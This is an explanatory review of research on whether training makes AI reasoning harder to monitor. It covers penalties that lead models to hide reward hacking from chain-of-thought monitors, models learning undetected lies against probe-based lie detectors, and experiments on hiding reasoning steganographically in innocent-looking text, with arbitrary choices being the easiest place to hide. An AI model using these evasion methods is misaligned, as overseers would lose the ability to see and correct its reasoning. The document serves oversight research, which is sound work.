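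The paper answers the objection about a single task. It also makes it less likely that the effect came from much trial and error, because spillover appeared whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose, without any redesign of the environments. It only partly answers the objection about the size of the effect. The word penalty eliminated detection, but with a judge the proportional drop was about the same as in the research note. The remaining objections stand. Reading a stored answer or following a hint is still an easy hack, honest work still cannot earn the reward in either task, and the researchers still designed the penalties to produce spillover. They also say that the results do not contradict earlier evidence that models rarely obfuscate reasoning they need to write down.

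The models were also small and came from one family. A commenter on the note expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their final response, which larger models may do. Nobody has yet published a test of this on frontier models.

Separate models also need more compute. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual amount, and in their early experiments training took 30% longer. Using a smaller model for the output could reduce the extra compute. Some developers already pass the reasoning to a second model to summarise it for users, so running two models may not be a great obstacle.

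Not every output reward has this effect. If training scores only whether the answer is right, r_output is zero and nothing can spill over. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with rewards only for correctness and format. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of cases a monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears. Training on a mixture of subjects raised this score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 by step 800. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04.

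One exception was Qwen3-4B, which became considerably less monitorable on coding questions after training on science alone. This is incidental opacity because no penalty was involved. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. The early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning had become a better account of how the model reached its answers.

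### Repairs, length limits and displayed reasoning

Other common practices put weaker pressure on the reasoning. For example, OpenAI repairs only the training tasks where its monitor has caught cheating. A single flag can prompt a repair, so silence in one attempt protects an exploit only if the other attempts are silent too. Suppose a model uses an exploit 1,000 times, with a 1% chance of mentioning it each time, and the monitor catches every mention. The chance that the exploit survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so silence in any one attempt does almost nothing to protect it.

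The exploits that survive will mostly be ones the model never wrote about, so the overseer is left with cheating that the monitor cannot detect, even though nothing taught the model to conceal it. Repairs could reward hiding if the model already almost never mentioned an exploit, but OpenAI found no sign of this.

The opacity that length penalties cause is incidental, but it can still be severe. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, propose a rule for when training causes such opacity. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning text. The two conflict if reasoning text that scores well cannot describe the computation the output requires. Requiring all reasoning to be in capitals creates no conflict, because a model can still describe a hack in capitals. A tight length penalty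 did create a conflict in a task that involved tracking coin flips. The model abbreviated its reasoning until a reader could no longer tell what the reasoning was about.

In their experiments, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier attempts to induce hiding failed. The rule predicts whether reasoning will become hard to monitor, but not which kind of opacity will result. For example, a penalty for mentioning a hack and a strict length limit can both conflict with the task, but only the penalty rewards the model for hiding something from a reader.

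Milder length penalties may even help. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), Luc Feron and a collaborator trained two small models on mathematics with the reward

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × s(z))

where accuracy is 1 or 0, z is how many standard deviations longer an attempt is than the average correct attempt at the same problem, and s converts z to a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.4, a correct attempt of average length earns 0.8 and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71.

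They then gave the models general-knowledge questions with a hint, and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. The more training had shortened the models' reasoning, the more often the reasoning included an acknowledgement of relying on the hint. About 59% of the improvement in the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B could not be explained by differences in length, and the researchers have no convincing explanation for it. An earlier paper had reported that length penalties reduce faithfulness, but it measured faithfulness by searching for words such as "professor". Feron and his collaborator used a language model to check whether the hint was presented as a reason for the answer. They largely reproduced the earlier result when they used the keyword method, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as faithful reasoning.

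This is consistent with the rule about conflicting rewards, since admitting to a hint takes only a few words. The penalty did make the model worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B correctly counted the spelling mistakes in a long text 94% of the time before training and 84% afterwards, partly because it had begun to check whole paragraphs instead of single words. In a coding task, the model often left out parts of a program that it had been told to return in full, and a language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission in advance. The model had learned a shortcut and did not mention it, but it had not been rewarded for staying silent, because no reader had objected to the shortcut.

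Preferences about displayed reasoning are more likely to reward hiding. Suppose users see a summary of the reasoning and rate a response lower when the summary mentions something objectionable, and developers train on those ratings. Reasoning whose summary contains nothing objectionable then gets higher ratings, so any resulting gaps in the reasoning are selected. The summariser weakens this pressure by leaving things out. If it includes 30% of the objectionable passages, about 30% of the penalty remains.

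There is little direct evidence about summaries, but some developers have applied similar pressure to the reasoning itself. *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* (2025) reviewed how developers train models whose weights are public. DeepSeek used a reward model, a network trained to imitate preferences, to score both R1's reasoning and its answers for harmlessness. MiniMax trained its M1 model's reasoning so heavily against a reward model that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards length. Preferences can clearly shape reasoning when they act on it directly, but it is unknown how much they shape it when they act only on a summary.

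Weak pressure may also matter more in a very large training run than in an experiment. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models by mistake, and reported no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) found this mostly reassuring but pointed to the scale involved. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of those scores, and the run contained ten trillion tokens, the amount of affected text would be

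10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

The last two inputs are guesses, since OpenAI has not published them. Redwood thinks even this small fraction could exceed the total training in almost all experiments on the subject. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected attempts than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change much. But a model might stop mentioning something rare, such as a wish for power that had appeared in 0.1% of the affected attempts, without any change in a general monitorability score.

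### Learning from an earlier model's reasoning

Redwood Research suspects that spillover and fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models could both matter more than the accidental grading. Developers often start training a reasoning model by having it imitate examples from an older one. DeepSeek prepared examples for R1 by filtering R1-Zero's output for readability. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed examples that contained guesswork, were incomprehensible, or reached an answer that didn't match the reasoning.

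Removing mismatched reasoning might make a model easier to monitor, but a filter that requires both a successful result and unobjectionable reasoning could teach a model to hide cheating. If the test of success has a loophole, the filter discards samples whose reasoning admits to exploiting it and keeps those whose reasoning doesn't mention it. A new model trained on the remaining samples could learn to cheat without saying so, and that opacity would be selected. *Open-weight training practices* raises this possibility but doesn't test it.

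Imitation without a filter is harder to classify. Suppose one model learns to hide cheating under a penalty, and its successor is trained to imitate its reasoning with no penalty at all. Hiding was not rewarded in the successor's training, so the opacity would count as incidental under the counterfactual test. But the opacity would not exist without the penalty on the first model. A comparison that starts with the successor's training would therefore miss the cause, and an outsider may not know which earlier models supplied the examples.

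A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that training a model to imitate even clean reasoning from a well-behaved model might teach it that its reasoning should look nice, so that it would not write about misbehaviour it later learned. The commenter guessed that this matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning, which then has time to change the habit. A reader of the 2025 research note proposed an experiment that would help settle this. It would fine-tune a model on solutions to the detector puzzles that never use the word "detector", continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, and check whether the word comes back.

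## Do models learn to hide from probes on their activations?

Penalties on a model's reasoning or output apply to text, but the model still has to compute whatever it is going to do, so a probe on its activations may detect what the text leaves out. In experiments so far, probes have kept working when training penalised only the text, but some stopped working when training penalised what the probe detected. Probes also fail for reasons unrelated to evasion, so a falling score is hard to interpret.

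### How a score can fall while the behaviour continues

Suppose that a layer has only two activations per token and that a probe for cheating has learned the weights (2, 1). The probe averages the weighted sums over the tokens and raises a flag if the result exceeds 3. In one attempt, the model cheats by editing a test, and its two tokens have the activations (1, 1) and (2, 1). The score is

[(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) + (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)] / 2 = (3 + 5) / 2 = 4

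and the probe flags it. An honest attempt with activations (0, 1) and (1, 0) scores 1.5 and passes.

After more training, the model might write exactly the same cheat with the activations (0, 2) and (0, 3). The representation has moved, so the score drops to 2.5 and the probe misses the cheat. The activations still contain the information, since a new probe with weights (0, 2) would score the cheat at 5 and the honest attempt at 1.

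The score can also fall because the model behaves in a way that was absent from the probe's training examples. If the model writes the expected answers into its code instead of editing the test, the activations might be (1, 0) and (1, 1), which also score 2.5, even though the network may represent everything as it did before. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running identical text through the model before and after training, as Gupta and Jenner (2025) did in *RL-Obfuscation*. If the text's score has fallen, the representation has changed.

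Both kinds of failure can happen without any pressure to evade the probe. Training on any task changes the network's weights, and so its activations. A probe may also have learned the wrong thing from the start. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers trained a truth probe on a number-comparison task in which the rule was always "greater", and it separated true from false perfectly. When they reversed the rule, the same probe got every case backwards at two of the layers they checked. A new probe fitted under the reversed rule was perfect at those layers. The old probe had apparently learned a shortcut based on the sizes of the numbers, which matched the truth only while the rule stayed the same.

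Longer responses can also make a probe fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that averaged over tokens, or read only the last token, were very sensitive to response length and began to miss reward hacking as responses grew during training. A probe with an attention step, which learns which tokens to weight most, was much more robust.

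A deception probe may miss a harmful model that isn't deceiving anyone. Haralambiev (2026) argues that such probes rely on an internal conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. A model that represented its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict, so the probe would not flag it, even though the model was hiding nothing.

As with written reasoning, explaining a drop in detection therefore requires a control run, in this case one with no probe in the reward. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating before training. It catches 60% after training without a penalty for being flagged, and 40% after the same training with that penalty. The 30 points lost without the penalty are incidental, and the further 20 lost with it are selected. Gupta and Jenner trained such a control model, rewarding it only for output quality.

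### When the text goes silent and the activations do not

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what a probe can detect after a penalty has stopped a model from revealing its cheating in its chain of thought. The researchers trained open models with a reward for the task and a penalty from a monitor that read the chain of thought, as OpenAI had done on its internal systems. The first environment, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, was a collection of short coding exercises in which a model could earn the reward honestly or by cheating. The second, Largest Island, was a grid task like the one in the spillover experiments, and a model could earn its reward only by cheating.

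In both environments, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat, and the monitor was fooled. Linear probes did much better. The researchers applied them to the residual stream at the tokens where the model was reasoning, and the probes still had high recall, meaning that they caught a large share of the hacks. (High recall is useful only if false alarms stay rare, since a probe that flagged everything would catch every hack.)

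This is roughly what one would expect, because the penalty depended on the text and not on the activations, and a model that is about to cheat has to represent something about the cheat to carry it out. The result suggests that the penalty changed what the models wrote more than what they computed. The models became opaque to the monitor but not to the probe. If a second monitor had succeeded on the same chain of thought, that would show that the information was in the text. The probe reads activations, so its success shows only that the information was in the model.

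The researchers also found that hacking decoupled the model's activations during reasoning from those during the answer. That would fit a model that works on an honest solution in its reasoning but does something else in its answer, though the difference could have other causes.

The word "knows" in the title may be too strong, because a probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples. That could be something that only accompanies cheating, such as a change in reasoning style. The programming environment is the better test, because a model can succeed honestly or dishonestly on the same kind of problem. In Largest Island, a well-trained model would presumably produce few honest attempts for comparison.

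A mismatch between a model's text and its activations also doesn't show that training caused the model to leave information out of the text. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found a similar mismatch without training the model to withhold anything. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could often predict the model's final answer from the very beginning of its reasoning, before a monitor reading the text could. On a broad test of knowledge, the best attention probes averaged 87.98% accuracy over all points in the reasoning, while linear probes that read a single token never exceeded 31.85%, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher with only the linear probes might have concluded that the model had not yet reached an answer.

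Researchers can look for hidden computation without labelled examples of cheating. In *Believe it or Not*, researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. It got 98% of answers right with the hints and 38% without them, and its reasoning never mentioned a hint. The researchers then looked for places where interpretability tools fitted to the original model could no longer reconstruct the new model's activations. These failures suggested that the new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. This method can show where training changed a model, but researchers still have to work out what the new computation does.

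Probes are most valuable when misbehaviour leaves little trace elsewhere. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected hacks almost perfectly but was still nearly useless, because the model was copying a value from the prompt and a basic text search detected the copying just as well.

### When a lie detector helps to set the reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a probe does influence training. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the lie denies it.

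They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. This imitates a developer whose cheaper raters prefer a pleasant lie unless an alarm sends it to a more careful reviewer. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

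At t = 0.7, lying earns −0.1 points on average, far less than the 1 point for telling the truth. Lying indiscriminately therefore lowers a model's reward, but the model can still gain if it finds the kinds of lies the probe misses.

Models trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group, found lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in the great majority of its answers, and nearly all of those lies escaped the detector. In the runs that Cundy and Gleave examined most closely, training with a detector that caught 57% of lies produced a model that lied 93% of the time, while training with one that caught 95% produced a model that lied 8% of the time.

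Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** This depended heavily on how many false alarms the developers would accept. At about one false alarm per 1,000 truthful answers, the detector caught around 68% of lies. At one per 100, it caught around 91%. A developer who insisted on very few false alarms could therefore end up training a liar.
- **Less exploration.** DPO, another common algorithm, learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model never tries out its own lies to see which ones succeed. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detection. Their lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, which suggests that they were picking up how often the labels favoured lies and not how to escape detection.
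- **A strong pull towards an honest model.** The training included a KL penalty for straying from an earlier, mostly honest version of the model. With the 68% detector, strengthening this penalty brought lying down towards zero, and weakening it led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the 91% detector, it made much less difference.

The detector always used the original model's activations, even when it scored answers that the trained model had written. Its scores could therefore be affected only by the wording of an answer, not by changes in the trained model's representations. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to write answers that a probe scores wrongly, but it cannot show whether they also learn to change their representations.

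Many of the lies that got past the detector still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all the training used one dataset. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what to expect from larger models. Lie detectors tend to work better on them, but larger models may also need fewer successful lies to learn from. Their tests at three sizes showed no clear trend.

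### Retraining the probe

Gupta and Jenner found that reinforcement learning can produce models that evade some activation monitors, sometimes including monitors not used in training, while other monitors remain robust. Their results suggest that fitting a new probe to the changed model can help if the probe's training data includes some of that model's new outputs. Without them, the new probe did only slightly better than the old one. Detection improved when the researchers replaced part of the data with new outputs, and levelled off once these made up about 5%. That would be about 30 texts if this probe had 600 training examples, like the study's other probes.

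This is encouraging because 30 examples is not many. But somebody would first have to find and label them without the probe that missed them, for example through human review, a different monitor, or a test with an independent measure of misbehaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) retrained probes continually while using them to improve a model. For harmfulness, the researchers used two small models that readily complied with dangerous requests, and for honesty they used Qwen3-14B. The probe gave each token a score z, with positive values indicating the unwanted property, and training reduced

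loss = max(0, 1 + z)

averaged over the tokens. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Another term discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, the activations crossed its boundary and the loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers refitted the probe after every model update, harmful compliance fell substantially. Honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, without loss of general ability.

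Strange behaviour sometimes replaced harmful compliance. At the selected stage of training, the models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many responses were broken text. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe can penalise unwanted responses, but it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Responses stayed coherent in the honesty training.

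Finally, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. The new probes scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88–0.89 and 0.99 on the original models. So the trained models still represented both properties in a way that a linear probe could read.

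These scores come from labelled texts in existing datasets. They show that a trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text that it reads. They are weaker evidence that a fresh probe would catch any harmful text the model still writes, and Gupta and Jenner's results suggest that the difference between reading and writing matters here.

### Training signal or held-out check?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on what interpretability tools find. They should train on a model's output and use the tools only to find out how the model produced it. If the tools influence training, training rewards the model for defeating them, and developers lose sight of its reasoning where they most need to see it. The essay quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who wrote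 that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (February 2026) that such training is at least worth studying. Some goals may be easier to specify with activations than with outputs, for example that a model should behave well for the right reasons and not because it has noticed a test. All training optimizes imperfect proxies for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept optimizing behaviour but forbid optimizing activations. He also expects training to find the solution that is easiest to learn, so a probe in the reward only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn.

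Commenters on Nanda's essay replied that developers mainly need a detector that has never been used in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on that too, they can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears from view, they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that developers can use many tools on activations, and that a non-linear probe or a probe for a different concept might still work when a linear one breaks. This is plausible, but models that learn to evade one monitor sometimes evade others too, so developers would need to test whether their reserve tool is independent of the one used in training.

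Another commenter pointed out that a reward model with a linear final step is essentially a probe, and that developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is limited because a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, so the model in training can't directly alter the activations that determine its score. A reward model is therefore more like Cundy and Gleave's detector than a probe on the model's own activations.

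Nanda worried more about probes that developers retrain regularly than about fixed ones. He thought that after training a model against a fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new probe that worked, but that constantly retraining the probe might eventually produce representations that no probe could easily read. The later experiments with retrained probes support his expectation about fixed ones, since new probes could still detect harmfulness after the models had evaded the originals. The experiments did not support his worry about retraining, although the models were small and much longer training could still produce the effect he feared. The results also count against Mowshowitz's "never", at least as a claim about what always happens.

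The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. One commenter expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless it has already been shown to cause hiding, and considers this backwards. Nanda thinks research into whether a technique causes hiding would be fairly easy and should be a high priority. He adds that interpretability has not yet proved useful as a held-out check, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If he is right, that is also a reason for caution about training on lie detectors, because inaccurate ones produced the most dishonest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

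## Can a model reason inside text that looks innocent?

If Nanda is right that no existing lie detector is trustworthy, overseers still depend heavily on the chain of thought. On long tasks, where a model needs its chain of thought as working memory, the absence of any trace of a plan there is evidence that the model did not make one. That inference fails if the model can reason steganographically, inside text that appears to be about something else. In experiments so far, this has been much harder for models to learn than the two simpler skills it combines, with one important exception.

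### Hidden messages, open codes and hidden reasoning

Suppose a model has to track a light switch that is initially off. The instructions are flip, leave, flip, flip, so the correct positions are on, on, off, on.

In steganographic messaging, the model receives those four positions and only has to hide them in a reply about, say, cooking. In encoded reasoning, the model receives only the instructions, works through them one at a time and writes each position as a private code word, which doesn't have to look normal. The coin-tracking models that Skaf and colleagues trained did roughly this. In steganographic reasoning, the model also receives only the instructions, but it has to hide its work in the reply about cooking. At each step it must recover the position it last hid, work out the next one and hide that too.

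A careful monitor checks a chain of thought for objectionable content and also for anything that has no business being there. Encoded reasoning fails the check for oddity, because a row of unexplained words is easy to notice even if nobody can read it. A hidden message can pass both checks, but it doesn't help the model think. The model must already know what it is hiding, so it either worked that out in its activations or wrote the working openly where the monitor could read it. Only steganographic reasoning passes both checks and also lets the model solve problems that it could not solve without writing. (Hidden messages are more of a worry when several models might coordinate.)

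In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) separates two other behaviours that people sometimes call steganographic. A model may give plausible but false reasons with nothing hidden in them, as OpenAI's penalised coding model did. It may also convey an attitude through ordinary wording, for instance by sounding more doubtful in its reasoning about one job applicant than about another. Both can mislead a monitor without involving a hidden calculation.

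Strange text can be harmless, and text that hides something can look normal. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore compare two readers of equal ability, a receiver who can decode the text and a sentinel who cannot:

steganographic gap = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

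If the text raises the receiver's accuracy on some task from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%, the gap is 35 percentage points. Measuring this gap doesn't require a definition of normal reasoning. But a hidden message or an openly strange code could produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model reasoned in the text.

### How to tell whether the text did any work

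A reply about cooking might contain all the right switch positions, but the model may have worked them out in its activations and then hidden the results in the text, which is messaging rather than reasoning. Researchers therefore need a baseline for how often the model gets the final position right when it has to answer immediately and write nothing else. If it scores 90% that way, a score of 90% with hidden working doesn't show that the working helped.

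The switch is a poor test because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so a network can process all the instructions in parallel. Schulz and colleagues also used a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups, in places numbered 0 to 4. One move shifts every cup up one place and brings the last cup round to the front. The other swaps the cups in places 0 and 1, and those in places 3 and 4. If the ball starts at 0, a shift followed by a swap leaves it at 0, but a swap followed by a shift leaves it at 2. Because order matters, a transformer of fixed size can follow only a limited number of these moves without writing anything down, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. The conjecture doesn't give the limit, so a transformer might still be able to follow a ten-move game without writing.

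The researchers switched off the chain of thought and had models hide their intermediate reasoning in their visible answers. This let them measure a model's ability to hide reasoning separately from its ability to control what it writes while thinking. GPT-5-mini acted as the monitor and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for material that didn't serve the visible task, with 3 or below counting as covert. Ordinary answers from existing datasets scored 3 or below at least 94% of the time, and answers with conspicuous additions usually scored higher. The monitor had no information about the encodings, and one that did could have decoded most of them directly.

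### Results with prompting and training

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models instructions and examples. Several could hide a message well. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, hid 87% of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models also had to work out the values, they were either accurate or covert, but essentially never both. In the shell game, no model did better with covert working than when it answered immediately, and only GPT-5.5 did better with an open code. More examples improved GPT-5.5's encoded reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning.

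When the models failed, they hid the first few values correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. This suggests that they worked out a few steps in their activations and wrote those down, but did not use what they had written to work out later steps.

The same pattern appeared under reinforcement learning. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on five-step switch problems, with a reward for encoding the right values and a discount for suspicion. Encoded reasoning was near perfect almost at once, and messaging within about 100 training steps. Steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% encoding accuracy by step 760, where guessing would give 50%. A model that got the first two positions right and guessed the other three would average

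(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 70%

so the model may have learned little beyond hiding what it could already work out. The need to look innocent doesn't explain the failure, because messaging faced the same discount. Nor does a bad choice of code. When the model designed its own, encoded reasoning reached 98% and messaging 99%, but steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

The model may have failed only because it never tried the behaviour, which left training nothing to reinforce. Schulz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six models on worked examples of one or both of these hidden tasks: a running sum that wraps back to zero at three, and the shell game. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy.

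| Model | Sum, messaging | Sum, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
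| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps in every case. They learned steganographic reasoning in only six cases, where it took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as messaging, and failed to learn it in the other five. Two of those failures are weak evidence that the models couldn't learn it, because Schulz and colleagues stopped Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, after only twice the messaging budget, and no model had succeeded that quickly. The other three failures are stronger evidence because those runs had about ten times the messaging budget.

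When the ability did appear, it could appear suddenly. On the running sum, Qwen did not hide a single nine-step sequence entirely correctly until training step 4,300, and its success rate on whole sequences stayed below 10% until around step 9,500. Within about 900 more training steps, the rate was above 90%. An evaluator who tested whole sequences at step 9,000 would have seen almost no sign of the ability, and a reward for complete sequences would have had almost no successes to reinforce.

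### An easier place to hide

In the exception, the visible task asked the model to pack items under a weight limit by trying many arbitrary combinations and keeping the best. The model could encode its hidden working in choices that didn't affect whether the answer looked reasonable. GPT-5.5 could do this from instructions and examples alone. After 24 switch instructions, it gave the right final position 92% of the time, compared with 46%, about chance, when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models lost track before the end.

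Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the eight that failed under prompting, but reinforcement learning took it from chance to 100% encoding accuracy on a nine-step version in about twenty training steps. That reward checked every hidden value, which real training would hardly ever do. Schulz and colleagues therefore tried rewarding only the final position, with the usual reduction for suspicion. The same model stayed near chance for all 40 training steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden intermediate values also became fully accurate, although the reward did not check them.

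The larger model learned to use hidden working simply because it helped with the answer, which is probably the most worrying result in the study. The model took the code from the prompt rather than inventing it, and its text was not covert by the researchers' standard. The suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was falling when training ended, but it was still around 4.

Tasks like this may not be rare. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many arbitrary choices in their ordinary work, such as what to name a variable, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

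### Did the successful models read their own hidden working?

High encoding accuracy does not show whether the model used what it hid. Error injection tests this more directly. The researchers change one value in the hidden working the model produced, then let the model continue from there.

For example, a running sum that wraps at three has the values 1, 0, 2, 0 for the inputs 1, 2, 2, 1. Suppose the researchers change the second value from 0 to 1. A model that reads its hidden working will carry the mistake forward and continue with 0 and 1. A model that recomputes the sum from the prompt will continue with 2 and 0.

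In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on the packing task, 84% and 71% of later values followed the injected mistake. In Qwen fine-tuned on the running sum, between 2.5% and 45% of later values followed a mistake injected at one of the first four positions, and 80% to 95% followed one injected later. The model could evidently recompute a sum over three or four steps, but beyond that it relied on the text. Three or four steps is also about as far as the unsuccessful models ever got, which is good evidence that they had been writing down values already worked out in their activations.

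Results for other models were more mixed. On the running sum, Nemotron-3-Super followed the mistake in 28% of later values and returned to the true sum in 43%, while Inkling-Small followed it in 53% and returned in 24%. The remaining values matched neither. Two models can therefore learn the same task from the same kind of examples and depend on the hidden text to different degrees. Models also would not normally encounter an altered trace, so the test shows which source a model relies on when the text and its internal calculation disagree, but not necessarily what happens when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive.

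### Why the combination might be hard

Each skill is easy to learn on its own, so the difficulty must come from combining them. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has to do too much in one forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces a token. To hide a message, the model must encode a known value and write suitable text. To reason in code, it must decode the last value, compute the next one and encode that. Steganographic reasoning requires it to do all of this at once, and a network may not develop a mechanism for that without long training.

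The packing task fits this explanation. Where the visible task leaves a choice open, the model has no competing work to do, so the problem is nearly as easy as encoded reasoning. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* similarly suggests that when a model reasons under constraints, meeting them may compete for computation with solving the problem. Neither piece of work tests the idea directly, but one could do so by varying how much freedom the visible text allows while keeping the hidden problem and the code the same.

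If the hypothesis is right, the difficulty may not last, because a larger network can do more in each forward pass. In the packing experiments, the larger or more capable model succeeded where others failed. But Inkling, the largest model in the fine-tuning experiments at 975 billion parameters, was still at chance on the running sum when its short run ended.

### Earlier attempts by prompting

The main earlier hint that models could reason this way came from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025). GPT-4.5 tracked a changing state correctly about 75.5% of the time with either of two subtle encodings, and 72.1% without one. Schulz and colleagues could not rerun the test on GPT-4.5 because OpenAI has retired it, so they used seven models of similar ability.

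They found a flaw in the baseline. The instructions for the encodings explained the hidden task a second time, and the baseline prompt did not. Adding only that explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. Against the corrected baseline, one encoding gave no advantage in any model. The other still helped two models, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up.

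The remaining advantage did not come from hidden reasoning either. When the researchers decoded the text, it matched the hidden states no better than chance, and answers with better-encoded text were no more likely to be right. Extra room to write did not explain the advantage, because one of the models stayed at baseline accuracy when asked to write a full ordinary answer first. Trying to encode each move may have led the models to work through the task one move at a time, even though they never used the code, but this has not been tested. The advantage was real, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly attributed it to hidden reasoning.

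A cover story, like the strings of dots in Merrill's work, might improve accuracy without containing any hidden working. Karpov therefore used a stricter baseline in which the model writes 400 full stops before it answers. Karpov chose arithmetic, equation and maze problems that each model could solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor missed it, and both the immediate answer and the full stops had failed on the same problem.

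Five Claude and GPT models never succeeded on more than 11% of the problems of any type, and in most cases they solved none. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops that it did not solve with covert reasoning, and none the other way round. GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 problems only with full stops and 11 only with covert reasoning, so covert reasoning was not always much worse than meaningless text, but it was never clearly better. Removing a lookup table that the models had to use for the code made no real difference, which is evidence against the idea that memorising the code was the obstacle.

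Karpov's models were much better at hiding sequences that they already knew. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits perfectly, and the monitor caught only about one in a hundred of its single-digit sequences. Average accuracy at this kind of messaging rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. However, some failures in such studies come from refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 would not attempt the encoding, so Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting experiments. GPT-5.2 refused but hid part of the sequence anyway in 6 of 644 trials.

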